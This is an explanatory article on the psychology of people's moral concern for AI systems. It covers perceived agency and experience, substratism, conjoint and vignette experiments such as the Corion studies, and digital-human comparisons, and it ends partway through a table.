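# What Predicts Moral Concern for AI: Perceived Minds, Substratism and Speciesism

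## How psychologists study moral concern for machines

Moral concern for a machine means treating its interests as mattering for their own sake, rather than because somebody owns the machine or would miss it. Psychologists study who does and doesn't extend this concern to robots, chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and why. Many of their papers use the term "moral consideration" instead, sometimes with a looser meaning. This research is about what people believe, and surveying the public cannot establish whether any machine actually has feelings.

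People may grant that a machine reasons well and still see little wrong in harming it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to each rate half of a list of 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest average of the AI systems on questions about planning and self-control, with 39 points. Jennie, a robotic companion puppy, had the lowest, with 22. But Jennie ranked first among the AI systems, though well below an ant, when participants rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Cicero ranked near the bottom of the 14 on these questions, with the voice assistant Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

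The usual explanation starts from an old distinction in moral philosophy between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, give the example of theft, which needs both a thief and a victim. An ordinary adult can fill either role. The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person grants moral concern. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, describes it as a boundary with some beings inside and others outside, although questionnaires often allow for degrees. One questionnaire asks people which of several circles a family member, a chicken, a redwood tree or a coral reef belongs in.

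### Two dimensions of perceived mind

A being's place in that circle seems to depend a good deal on the mind that people see in it. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities to another being, whether or not it has them. Most research on machines builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Researchers had generally assumed that people place minds on a single scale, from no mind to a full human one. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* tested this assumption with an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. The survey described Kismet as a "sociable" machine that responds to people with its gaze,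 facial expression, posture and babbling sounds.

Each survey had one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of the thirteen characters on a five-point scale. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities such as hunger, fear, memory and planning, and another six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. A total of 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. They were volunteers who found the site through links. They were mostly white and Christian, with an average age of 30.

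The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character and looked at which capacities rose and fell together. For example, characters that scored high on hunger tended to score high on fear. Factor analysis, a technique that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions, reduced the 18 capacities to two. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, formed a dimension the researchers named experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, formed agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself.

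Experience and agency are not cleanly separate. Together they accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings, but experience accounted for 88% and agency for 8%. Ratings of hunger followed experience almost perfectly and agency hardly at all, while ratings of self-control did the reverse. Ratings of consciousness and thought followed both dimensions about equally. Two years later, Gray and Wegner pointed out that rotating the axes would describe the same data with one dimension for the overall amount of mind and another running from experience to agency. Other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, as Ladak and colleagues note, though the two-dimensional structure has held up in work on robots.

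Respondents saw the robot Kismet as an agent that hardly feels. They rated its agency between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, and its experience about level with the dead woman's. God had a similar profile, with much agency and little experience, while the infant had little agency and much experience.

Two of the personal judgments connected these profiles to morality. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers had a correlation of 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience (1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation). Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers had a correlation of 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to responsibility,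 and experience to rights. The evidence for the link between experience and rights is a little indirect, because a respondent may find it painful to harm the family dog out of fondness, without judging that harming a dog is a worse wrong. The correlations are also based on only 13 characters.

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) explains the link by proposing that people understand a wrong as one mind intending harm and another suffering it. On this account, people blame only beings they see as able to intend and control their actions, and protect only beings they see as able to suffer. They shield a puppy from harm but do not hold it responsible for injustice, while they give a corporation responsibilities but few rights. Debates about abortion and animal experiments center on what the fetus or the animal can feel, and people who want adolescents tried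 as adults emphasize how well adolescents can plan. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray said that anyone who sees feelings in a man in a persistent vegetative state will feel that it is wrong "to pull the plug on him".

This fits the ratings of Cicero and Jennie fairly well, since Jennie also had the highest experience score of any AI system. But in the same study, people rated a river high as a moral patient while attributing almost no mind to it. Tesla's self-driving car was among the four AI systems rated highest as moral patients, despite having hardly any perceived experience. All four have physical bodies, which may itself affect the ratings. Answers also depend on which mental capacity a researcher asks about. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pain and pleasure as a rock, yet a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on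 Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 300 US residents in which 67% attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. That 67% includes people who attributed even slight consciousness to it, and consciousness is not purely a matter of feeling, as the 2007 ratings suggested.

### Anthropomorphism, speciesism and substratism

Anthropomorphism means seeing human traits in something that is not human. *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people are more likely to do this when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand the thing or interact with it effectively, and when they lack company. Researchers also use the word for designs that invite this response, such as a robot with a face, so a claim that anthropomorphism raises moral concern may be about the robot or about the person looking at it. Anthropomorphism also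 overlaps with mind perception, because a question about whether a robot has emotions could appear in a measure of either.

Speciesism means giving a being different moral worth because of its species. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, 2022) uses a broader definition that includes worse treatment as well as lower standing. The bias can favour humans over all other animals, or some animals over others, as when a person cares about dogs but not pigs. Somebody who values a chimpanzee above an ant because the chimpanzee feels more is judging by minds rather than species, and would have to value the ant more if it felt more. Pauketat notes that people high in speciesism also tend to score higher on racism and sexism, which is one reason psychologists suspected that a similar prejudice might apply to machines.

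That suspected prejudice, giving an AI less moral worth because it is made of non-biological material, is called substratism. The paper *Substratism* introduces a scale to measure the bias and contrasts silicon and wires with flesh and blood. Someone who believes that a robot and a dog feel pain equally, but that the robot's pain counts for less because circuits produce it, is showing substratism. A person who disregards the robot because they think it feels nothing has made a judgment about its mind, which may be right or wrong but is not a bias against silicon. In practice the two attitudes are hard to tell apart, since most people who dismiss a machine's interests also doubt that it has any.

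### What "predicting" moral concern means

Researchers in this field use the term "predictors" of moral concern for findings of quite different strength. A predictor can be a feature of the machine, such as a humanlike face or a cry of protest when somebody hits it. Researchers can randomly assign people to see a robot with or without the feature. If the two groups then differ in moral concern, the feature is the likely cause.

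Other predictors are traits of the observer. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, examined many of these, including social dominance orientation (a preference for societies in which some groups stand above others), identification with science fiction fans, and perceived threat, which they divided into realistic threat to jobs, resources or safety and identity threat to what makes humans distinctive. Researchers can't randomly assign traits such as being a science fiction fan, so findings about them may have other explanations. Such findings can also arise by chance. In the 2007 survey, Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did, but this was one of 234 comparisons between groups. Twenty-three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual 5% threshold.

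A predictor of moral concern is often only statistically associated with it, and the cause is unknown. Seeing more feeling in robots may lead people to care about them more, but caring more can also lead people to see more feeling in them. A 2012 paper by Gray and colleagues recounts an experiment about animals in which researchers told some people to eat beef jerky. Those people then saw less mind in cows than people who had eaten cashews.

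A small invented example is enough to explain the statistics. Suppose that 200 people fill in three questionnaires: how much science fiction they read, how much feeling they see in a household robot, and how much moral concern they have for it. Reading has a correlation of 0.30 with concern. Perceived feeling has a correlation of 0.45 with concern, and the correlation between reading and perceived feeling is 0.50. (Negative correlations, down to −1, would mean that one score falls as the other rises.)

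Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in people's concern that is associated with the predictor. Perceived feeling alone explains about 20%, and reading science fiction alone explains 9%. Together they explain 21%, well below their sum, because the people who read science fiction are largely the same people who see feeling in the robot.

To separate the two, a researcher enters both into a regression, an equation that estimates concern from several predictors at once. The result for each predictor is often reported as a standardized coefficient, written β. It is the change in the outcome, measured in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in that predictor while the others stay fixed. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. In the example, β is 0.40 for perceived feeling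 and 0.10 for reading. If the standard deviation of the concern scores is 20 points and two people read equally much, the one who scores one standard deviation higher on perceived feeling is predicted to score about 8 points higher on concern.

The association for reading has dropped from 0.30 to 0.10, and mediation is one possible explanation. Perhaps reading leads people to see feeling in robots, and seeing it leads them to care. The indirect effect would be 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20, which together with the remaining 0.10 equals the original 0.30. Perceived feeling would then account for two thirds of the association. But the numbers would be the same if the causal order were different, for example if people who already cared about robots sought out stories about them and came to see feeling in them.

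Published coefficients are not always standardized. Ladak and colleagues report theirs in points on 0 to 100 scales. Across the 14 AI systems, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 0.43 more points of moral patiency (standing as a moral patient), and each extra point of agency with 0.20 more. Agency therefore also predicted moral patiency, which would not be expected if only experience were tied to rights. The two dimensions explained 18% of the variance. A model that also included the 12 other entities, and whether each entity was an AI, explained 48%. Because the share of variance explained depends as much on the range of beings in a study as on the strength of a predictor, comparing it across studies is risky.

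Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, tested whether the mind people perceive in a humanlike robot helps explain their unease about it, although they did not measure moral concern. They recruited people in subway stations and dining halls and showed them a 12-second video of the robot Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, with only the wiring visible. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale) and attributed more capacity for pain and fear ("experience") to the robot, but no more agency. When both were entered in a regression, perceived experience predicted unease with a coefficient of 0.42, and perceived agency barely predicted it. A mediation test suggested that the face made people uneasy partly because it made the robot seem able to feel.

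Up to that point the researchers had only measured perceived experience. In their second experiment they varied it by giving 45 people different descriptions of a supercomputer. Average unease was 3.27 when the description included hunger, fear and other emotions, 1.36 when it included planning and self-control, and 1.22 when it was of an ordinary but very powerful computer. This is much better evidence that perceived experience causes unease. It also suggests that perceived feeling may not simply make people kinder to machines, since the capacity associated with moral concern also unnerves people when they see it in a computer.

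In their review *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) found 294 works on whether robots, software and other artificial entities deserve moral consideration. Psychologists had led only 20 of them. In five papers, researchers had surveyed people on whether such entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%, but the questions and samples differed too much to show a trend. Experiments had linked moral consideration to humanlike appearance, emotional capacities and apparent autonomy, but Harris and Anthis saw a notable lack of data on public attitudes and called for surveys of a far wider range of predictors.

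## Experiments that vary the features of an AI

It is hard to change one feature of a machine without changing another. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos in which humans abuse a robot. People who saw a two-legged robot or a humanoid reported a little over half a standard deviation more anger than people who saw a spider-like robot. But the abuse also differed. In the spider video, someone breaks off the robot's legs one by one. In the other two videos, people kick, push or hit the robot, and they also taunt the humanoid. The extra anger could be a response to a humanlike shape, the bullying, or both.

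### Eleven features at once

Conjoint experiments get around this problem by varying many features randomly and independently. They are most common in marketing, where they might be used to measure how much a phone's battery matters to buyers compared with its camera. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used one to compare 11 features of AIs, chosen after reviewing earlier studies and asking a separate group of people how important 24 candidate features were.

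The 1,163 participants, all living in the United States, each completed 13 tasks. In each task, they read side-by-side descriptions of two "artificial beings" and chose which would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings could be robots, computer programs or virtual copies of human brains, including ones that do not exist yet. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features, which stayed the same across tasks while their levels varied. For example, one being might cooperate with humans "to a great extent" and express emotions "not at all", while the other did the reverse.

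Because the levels were random, the beings that expressed emotions were on average no more cooperative, intelligent or humanlike than the beings that did not. If participants chose them more often, the reason must be the emotions or chance, and chance was unlikely to have much effect with about 19,000 descriptions per feature. The average marginal component effect is the change in the probability that participants choose a being when one of its features changes, averaged over all combinations of its other features. For strong emotion expression, it was 22 percentage points. Participants always picked one of two beings, so the overall average was 50%, and an effect of this size means that they picked strongly emotional beings about 61% of the time and unemotional ones about 39%.

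The table shows the effects of nine features in percentage points, compared with a being that lacks the feature altogether.

| Feature | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11 | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 10 | 22 |
| Recognizes emotions | 11 | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 10 | 18 |
| Physical body | 7 (robot-like) | 16 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 7 | 12 |
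| Communicates in human language | 7 | 11 |
| Acts without human control | 6 | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 6 | 9 |

The other two features were intelligence and purpose. Every being had at least some intelligence, since many of the other features would make no sense without it. Participants were 8 points more likely to choose a being that was intelligent "to a great extent" than one that was "somewhat" intelligent, and the same step in cooperation had about the same effect. They were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being that existed for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one that existed for companionship.

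All 11 features made harming an AI seem more wrong, but only relative to harming another AI. Participants had to pick one of the two even if they thought neither was wrong. In an earlier manuscript on the same experiment, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis checked whether this distorted the results. People who thought it could never be wrong to harm an artificial being responded to the features much as everyone else did, except perhaps to intelligence. Women responded more strongly than men to emotions, language and moral judgment, and conservatives gave more weight to an AI's body than liberals and moderates did, though some of these differences were no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

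It is debatable what the strongest features have in common. The manuscript compares two explanations, mind perception and "humanness." Under the humanness account, people care about a being to the extent that it resembles a human in any respect, including its looks and behavior. In the manuscript's count, five features favored humanness, four fitted both accounts, damage avoidance fitted neither, and none favored mind perception alone. These counts depend a good deal on how one sorts the features. Moral judgment counted toward humanness because it can reflect warmth toward others, which should matter a lot under that account. But it could also belong with the refined capacities that separate humans from animals, which should matter less.

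The published paper emphasizes prosociality instead. Of the five strongest features, all but the human-like body concern how an AI treats people or responds to them. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may grant the most concern to AIs with good intentions because they find AIs threatening, but they did not measure perceived threat in this experiment. Emotion expression also doesn't fit neatly under prosociality, because an AI could express anger or contempt.

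### Behavior without feelings

Ladak and colleagues told participants that a being "expresses emotions" rather than that it feels them, because some people think an AI cannot have feelings and would struggle to judge one that supposedly did. Participants who think AIs can feel could still infer feelings from the behavior, while the rest could respond to the behavior alone.

However, the 22 points for emotion expression mix these two groups. One person may have chosen the emotional being because it might suffer, and another because its distress would be unpleasant to watch. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much actual feelings would matter to people who believed the being had them. People may not believe that an AI feels the emotions it displays. In the experiments in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants doubted that a robot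 could feel much pain, even when it could detect and simulate emotions.

The wording may also explain the modest effect of damage avoidance. Mind perception and humanness accounts both predict a large effect, because a being that avoids damage seems able to be hurt. But a robot vacuum avoids damage when it backs away from a staircase, and few people would conclude that it is afraid of falling. Conversely, behavior that has little to do with emotion can suggest an inner life. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Kang and colleagues identified eight traits that can lead people to see a chatbot as conscious, including logical reasoning, fluency and unexpectedness as well as empathy.

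### Separating autonomy from sentience

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, told people outright that an AI could feel. They wanted to separate sentience from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, because stories about AI tend to combine the two. People's ordinary concepts of sentience and autonomy also overlap, as participants in a pilot study associated free will with both.

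The four main experiments had 2,702 participants in total, all US adults, who read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. One experiment, with 254 people, compared an autonomous Corion with a non-autonomous one. The autonomous Corion can turn itself on whenever it likes. When a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, it turns itself on, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until somebody needs a calculation. Another experiment, with 256 people, compared a sentient Corion, which feels intense pleasure from the breeze, with a non-sentient one, which feels nothing.

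These experiments left the other capacity unspecified. Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The larger of the two also left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels were affecting people's answers.

People saw more mind in Corion when it was described as autonomous or sentient. On a 0-to-100 scale covering thinking and feeling, autonomy alone added about 28 points and sentience alone about 45. People also inferred each capacity from the other. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it was not, and those who read only that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher.

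Moral concern changed much less. One reason may be that the questions were about robots and AIs in general, such as whether they deserve respect and whether fairness applies to them, so a story about one assistant had to change people's view of the whole category. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. The figures for the two crossed experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

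| Outcome | Capacity | Tested alone | Crossed, with labels | Crossed, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs deserve good treatment | Autonomy | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | Sentience | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | Autonomy | 0.33 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.18 |
| | Sentience | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AIs may be harmful | Autonomy | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| | Sentience | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |

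Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral concern more than autonomy does. Sentience had the stronger effect in both crossed experiments, but the difference was small in the larger one, and autonomy did slightly better when each capacity appeared alone. In their meta-analysis of all four experiments, sentience had an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. These averages are weak evidence about moral concern in particular because they cover every outcome, including perceived mind, where sentience had a very large advantage.

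Autonomy had an effect of 0.44 on good treatment when participants knew nothing about Corion's feelings, but less than 0.25 when they had read whether it could feel. Without that information, some participants probably inferred feelings from Corion's autonomy. This would mean that roughly half of the apparent effect of autonomy was really an effect of assumed sentience, while the other half seems to come from autonomy itself. The comparison is only suggestive because it uses separate samples.

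In the largest experiment, moral concern was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and having both did not raise it significantly above having either one. The conjoint experiment, by contrast, showed no systematic sign that the effect of one feature depended on the others. The methods may explain this difference, because an extra feature can always change a choice between two beings, whereas agreement that AIs deserve respect can level off.

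Autonomy made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that included it. Sentience did so only when it appeared alone, and people could then assume that a sentient AI was also autonomous. Autonomy had no effect on support for banning advanced AI, while sentience increased support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the last.

### Where real systems fall

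The rating study of 26 entities included 14 real AIs, unlike Corion, which is imaginary. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each one. They rated the AIs very low on experience, from 5 points out of 100 for the Roomba to 17 for the robot puppy Jennie. The companion chatbot Replika and the humanoid robot Sophia had the next highest scores. Most of the others, including ChatGPT and Tesla's self-driving car, had scores similar to one another.

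Scores for agency were higher. The game-playing programs Cicero and AlphaZero scored near the top, along with Sophia and the Tesla. The chatbots were in the middle, and Siri, Alexa and the Roomba were lower. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from a human toddler's.

The order changed when Ladak and colleagues asked about morality. The AIs' scores as moral patients ranged from 18 points for the Roomba to 36 for Jennie, all above the rock's 12. Jennie, Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot and the Tesla had the highest scores. The chatbots followed, ahead of the voice assistants and the game-playing programs.

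Scores varied more for moral agency. The researchers measured it by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The Roomba scored 23 points and the Tesla 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. Wysa, a chatbot for mental health support, came next with Sophia and Replika, while ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. Cicero, which led on planning and self-control, scored higher than only the Roomba and AlphaZero. Perhaps people were thinking about the harm each AI could do. A car can kill somebody and a mental health chatbot can seriously harm a vulnerable person, but Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, has few ways to hurt anyone.

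### Whether experience matters more than agency

The best evidence that perceived experience predicts moral concern more strongly than perceived agency is the rating study, in which the coefficient for experience was about twice as large. But agency was a stronger predictor for AIs than for other entities. In a model covering all 26 entities, each additional point of agency was associated with 0.13 more points of moral patiency for the non-AI entities and 0.25 more for the AIs.

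Perceived experience also leaves much of the difference in moral concern unexplained, because existing AIs differ so little in it. Jennie scored 12 points higher than the Roomba on experience. Each point of experience predicts 0.43 points of moral patiency, so Jennie should have scored about 5 points higher on moral patiency, but the actual difference was 17.5. Agency can't explain the rest, since Jennie had the lowest agency score of any AI. Something other than perceived mind must account for much of people's concern for the puppy.

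In the conjoint experiment, expressing emotions had about twice the effect of autonomy, language or a complex program, as expected if experience matters more than agency. But acting on moral judgments had at least as large an effect as expressing emotions, and recognizing emotions had nearly as large an effect. The 2007 survey that introduced the two dimensions of mind had classed both morality and emotion recognition as agency. None of the features reduced concern, although moral typecasting, the theory that people tend to see a being as either a moral agent or a moral patient, suggests that signs of moral agency could do so.

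Agency may be too broad a category to be useful here. Acting on moral judgments and running without supervision are both forms of agency, but acting on moral judgments had more than twice the effect on people's choices. Experience seems to matter more than mere competence, but it is much less clear whether it matters more than good character. Even autonomy mattered only slightly less than experience in the Corion experiments.

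### Whether human-likeness works only by suggesting a mind

If moral concern depends only on perceived mind, a humanlike body should matter only because it makes people think the AI has a mind. Appearance can have this effect, as the robot Kaspar's face did. But in the conjoint experiment, a humanlike body raised moral concern by 16 points even though participants also read about other features that suggest a mind. Ladak and colleagues take this as a sign that the body matters in itself.

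That inference is weaker than it looks, because participants could still have assumed that a being with a human-like body feels more. Randomization ensured only that beings with human-like bodies did not, on average, express more emotion in their descriptions, and the researchers did not ask participants how much mind they saw in each being. The absence of interactions is better evidence. If a human-like body matters only because it suggests feeling, it should matter less when the being already expresses strong emotions, and the researchers found no systematic pattern of that kind.

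Having any kind of body may also matter. In the conjoint experiment, a robot-like body added 7 points. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency in the rating study all have bodies, but only Sophia's is humanoid. One reason may be that damage to a physical thing is easier to picture than harm to Siri. People may also have been thinking of the cost to the owner, although a supplementary analysis suggested this was unlikely to explain the ratings.

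People can also feel bad for a robot while denying that it has a mind. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers from what appear to be the same 201 people who watched the robot abuse videos. "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings," one of them wrote. Many others criticized the abusers, and one asked whether someone who bullies a machine would also bully a child. That worry is about children, so a person could have it without feeling any moral concern for the robot.

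The claim that human-likeness affects moral concern only by suggesting a mind seems too strong. It is unknown how much of its effect depends on perceived mind, because the conjoint experiment varied the AI's body without measuring how much of a mind people thought it had. Another approach is to describe the same mind each time and vary what it is made of, as in experiments with digital humans, which are hypothetical exact computer simulations of a person.

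### The limits of vignettes

The conjoint and Corion experiments used vignettes, or short written descriptions, and reading the words "human-like physical body" is different from seeing one. Ladak and colleagues looked for signs that very humanlike or very emotional AIs put people off. They found that the highest level of a feature generally had about twice the effect of the middle level, with no decline at the highest level. The descriptions may have been too abstract to make anybody uneasy. Unease also may not reduce concern. In the robot abuse videos, viewers found the two-legged robot eerier than the spider-like one, but they were also angrier on its behalf.

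The ranking of features also depends in part on how people interpret the wording of the levels, since "somewhat" complex and "somewhat" cooperative need not represent equal degrees of each feature. "Harm" is ambiguous because it could mean kicking a robot or deleting a program. The researchers asked 20 more people about this. These participants mostly took harm to mean any physical or psychological damage, and they explained their choices by what the AI was like.

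Participants may not fully accept what they read. People who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average. Nearly all of this evidence comes from US residents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Fewer experiments have people do something to a machine. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes work by Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University, who asked people to shake a robot. They were more likely to feel guilty if it cried or widened its eyes sadly than if it did nothing. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the United States played a three-round game with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round they could harm it for a small bonus or spare it. It vividly simulated suffering when harmed and thanked them when spared. They generally doubted that AIs can suffer,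 yet on average they harmed it in fewer than half of the rounds (1.4 of three).

This suggests that people are reluctant to harm an AI in real choices as well as hypothetical ones. It is less clear whether they are reluctant for the AI's sake. In earlier results from the game, reported in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), many participants called harming the AI "just wrong", while others thought it would reflect bad character or a tendency to harm others.

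## Experiments with AIs described as equal to humans

Several researchers have run experiments in which they tell participants that an AI has the mind of a human, then compare moral concern for the AI with moral concern for a human. If participants accept the description, any gap should reflect the AI's substrate, the material it runs on. The same reasoning applies to an exact computer simulation of a person, with the same memories, thoughts and pains. Someone who cares less about the simulation than about the person can't defend this by saying that the simulation has a lesser mind.

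Experiments with imaginary AIs allow a cleaner comparison than any in research on speciesism, because researchers can stipulate that the AI's mind is the same as a human's. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that people grant more moral concern to humans with severe mental disabilities than to monkeys that are more intelligent, but humans and monkeys differ in many ways besides species.

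Describing an AI as equal to humans helps test for bias against silicon only if participants believe the description and it rules out other differences that might matter morally. A robot has a manufacturer and probably an owner, and a simulated person might have a backup copy. Thinking that deleting a being with a backup is less serious than killing one without a backup is not a bias against silicon.

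### A person labeled as a robot

De Freitas and colleagues, who work in marketing, studied how people would react to robots indistinguishable from humans. They began with interviews, in which most people preferred humans to such robots, even after assurances that the two would be the same in every way they could detect. Many eventually gave biology as the reason, saying that being a living organism has value in itself. They also thought a robot would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy.

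In Study 1, 204 participants watched a short video of a very realistic robot head. Some then saw a photograph of an existing humanoid robot. The rest saw a photograph of a person, described to one group as a human and to another as an advanced humanoid robot. Participants rated how "creeped out," uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with the robot or person.

In Study 2, some of the 301 participants saw a photograph of a woman described as a pharmacy employee. Others saw the same photograph but read that she was an advanced humanoid robot working at the pharmacy, and a third group saw a real robot named Erica. Participants rated how comfortable they would be shopping at the pharmacy and how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul.

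The table shows average ratings from these studies and two others, on scales from 0 to 10. Higher numbers mean more comfort, a better evaluation or more of the quality being rated.

| Study | Rating | Existing robot | Person labeled a robot | Person labeled a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comfort | 4.30 | 5.67 | 7.01 |
| 2 | Comfort | 3.92 | 5.35 | 9.11 |
| 2 | Consciousness and soul | 0.90 | 1.68 | 8.60 |
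| 3 | Service evaluation | – | 5.27 | 6.83 |
| 3 | Consciousness, soul, empathy, meaning | – | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| 5 | Service evaluation | – | 5.67 | 6.44 |

The label alone made people less comfortable with the same faces. It also removed nearly all of the consciousness and soul that people saw in the pharmacy employee, so they rated her only slightly higher than Erica on these qualities. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people were uncomfortable because they didn't think the robot had these qualities, and a mediation test was consistent with this. But most of the support comes from the difference between the human and the robots. The correlation between comfort and seeing consciousness and a soul was 0.63 across all three groups, but 0.18 among people who rated one of the two robots.

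Studies 1 and 2 also didn't really test responses to an AI with a mind equal to a human's. The researchers gave the pictured person a label and, in Study 2, a few job skills, such as answering questions and working the till. Participants could decide that the robot wasn't conscious without contradicting the description.

Study 3 came closer to describing an AI as equal to humans. Half of the 201 participants read that a woman in a photograph represented a robot of the near future, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way." According to the text, such robots would look and move like humans, pass as human in long conversations, and do everything at work that human employees can. These details all concern appearance and behavior. The text did not mention feelings, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that the robot has no inner experience.

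Participants in Study 3 also rated how far the store employee was a "living organism" and a "biological being." The employee described as human averaged 7.62 out of 10 and the robot 0.95. When De Freitas and colleagues controlled for these ratings and for perceived consciousness, soul, empathy and meaning, the label no longer predicted how people evaluated the service. They conclude that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological. That may be true, but asking whether a robot is a biological being is almost the same as asking which description the participant read. Controlling for the answers would therefore remove the label's effect whether people were reacting to biology or to something else about robots. The indirect effect was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 2.33. The human's average rating was oddly low too, and some participants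 may have doubted what they read.

In Study 5, De Freitas and colleagues tested which people accounted for the gap. They replaced the animals in a speciesism questionnaire with robots, producing items such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans." Of the 900 people who answered it, 688 returned for the main survey two days later, and 610 gave complete answers. One group evaluated a store with a human employee, and another evaluated a store with a perfectly humanlike robot employee. A third group rated an employee presented as human, learned that she was a robot, and then rated her again.

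Participants who scored above 4.4 on the 0-to-10 trait scale, about 65% of the sample, rated the store 1.27 points lower when its employee was a robot. For the other 35%, the difference was 0.17 points in the robot's favor and not statistically significant. The scale measures views about what robots are worth and how humans may use them, so it is not very surprising that people who think little of robots prefer stores without them. This makes the result weaker evidence that a bias drives the gap than it first appears. In the group that learned the truth late, second ratings averaged 5.53 and did not vary with trait scores. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that even people with little bias may have resented the deception.

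None of these four studies measured moral concern as an outcome. A shopper might want a human pharmacist because they enjoy the conversation or worry about jobs, while believing that torturing a robot would be just as wrong as torturing a human. Comfort can also move in the opposite direction from moral concern. The supercomputer with emotions in Gray and Wegner's experiment made people more uneasy, although people usually show more concern for things they think can feel. But the two do not always move in opposite directions, since a video arguing that robots could have conscious minds increased comfort in a different experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

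The researchers also preregistered only Study 5 of these four, publicly recording their plan before collecting the data. That study had the smallest gap between the human and the robot, at 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 to 1.52 in Studies 1 to 3. This is a reason to rely less on the earlier results, but it does not prove that they were inflated, since the studies asked somewhat different questions.

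### Digital humans and chimpanzees

Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola asked directly about harm in a 2024 study, which Caviola also discusses in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*. They recruited 400 people in the United States, who matched the national population in age, gender and political orientation, and kept the data from 397. They told participants that digital humans would reproduce a person's body, brain and mental activity in exact detail, and would therefore have the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. They described chimpanzees as equal to humans in these capacities too.

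Participants then compared both beings with a typical human on scales from 0 to 100. On the harm scale, 100 meant that harming the being would be as bad as harming a typical human. An AI model later tried to persuade participants to care more about one of the two beings. The averages below come from before that conversation.

| Compared with a typical human | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
|---|---|---|
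| How bad it is to harm | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 |

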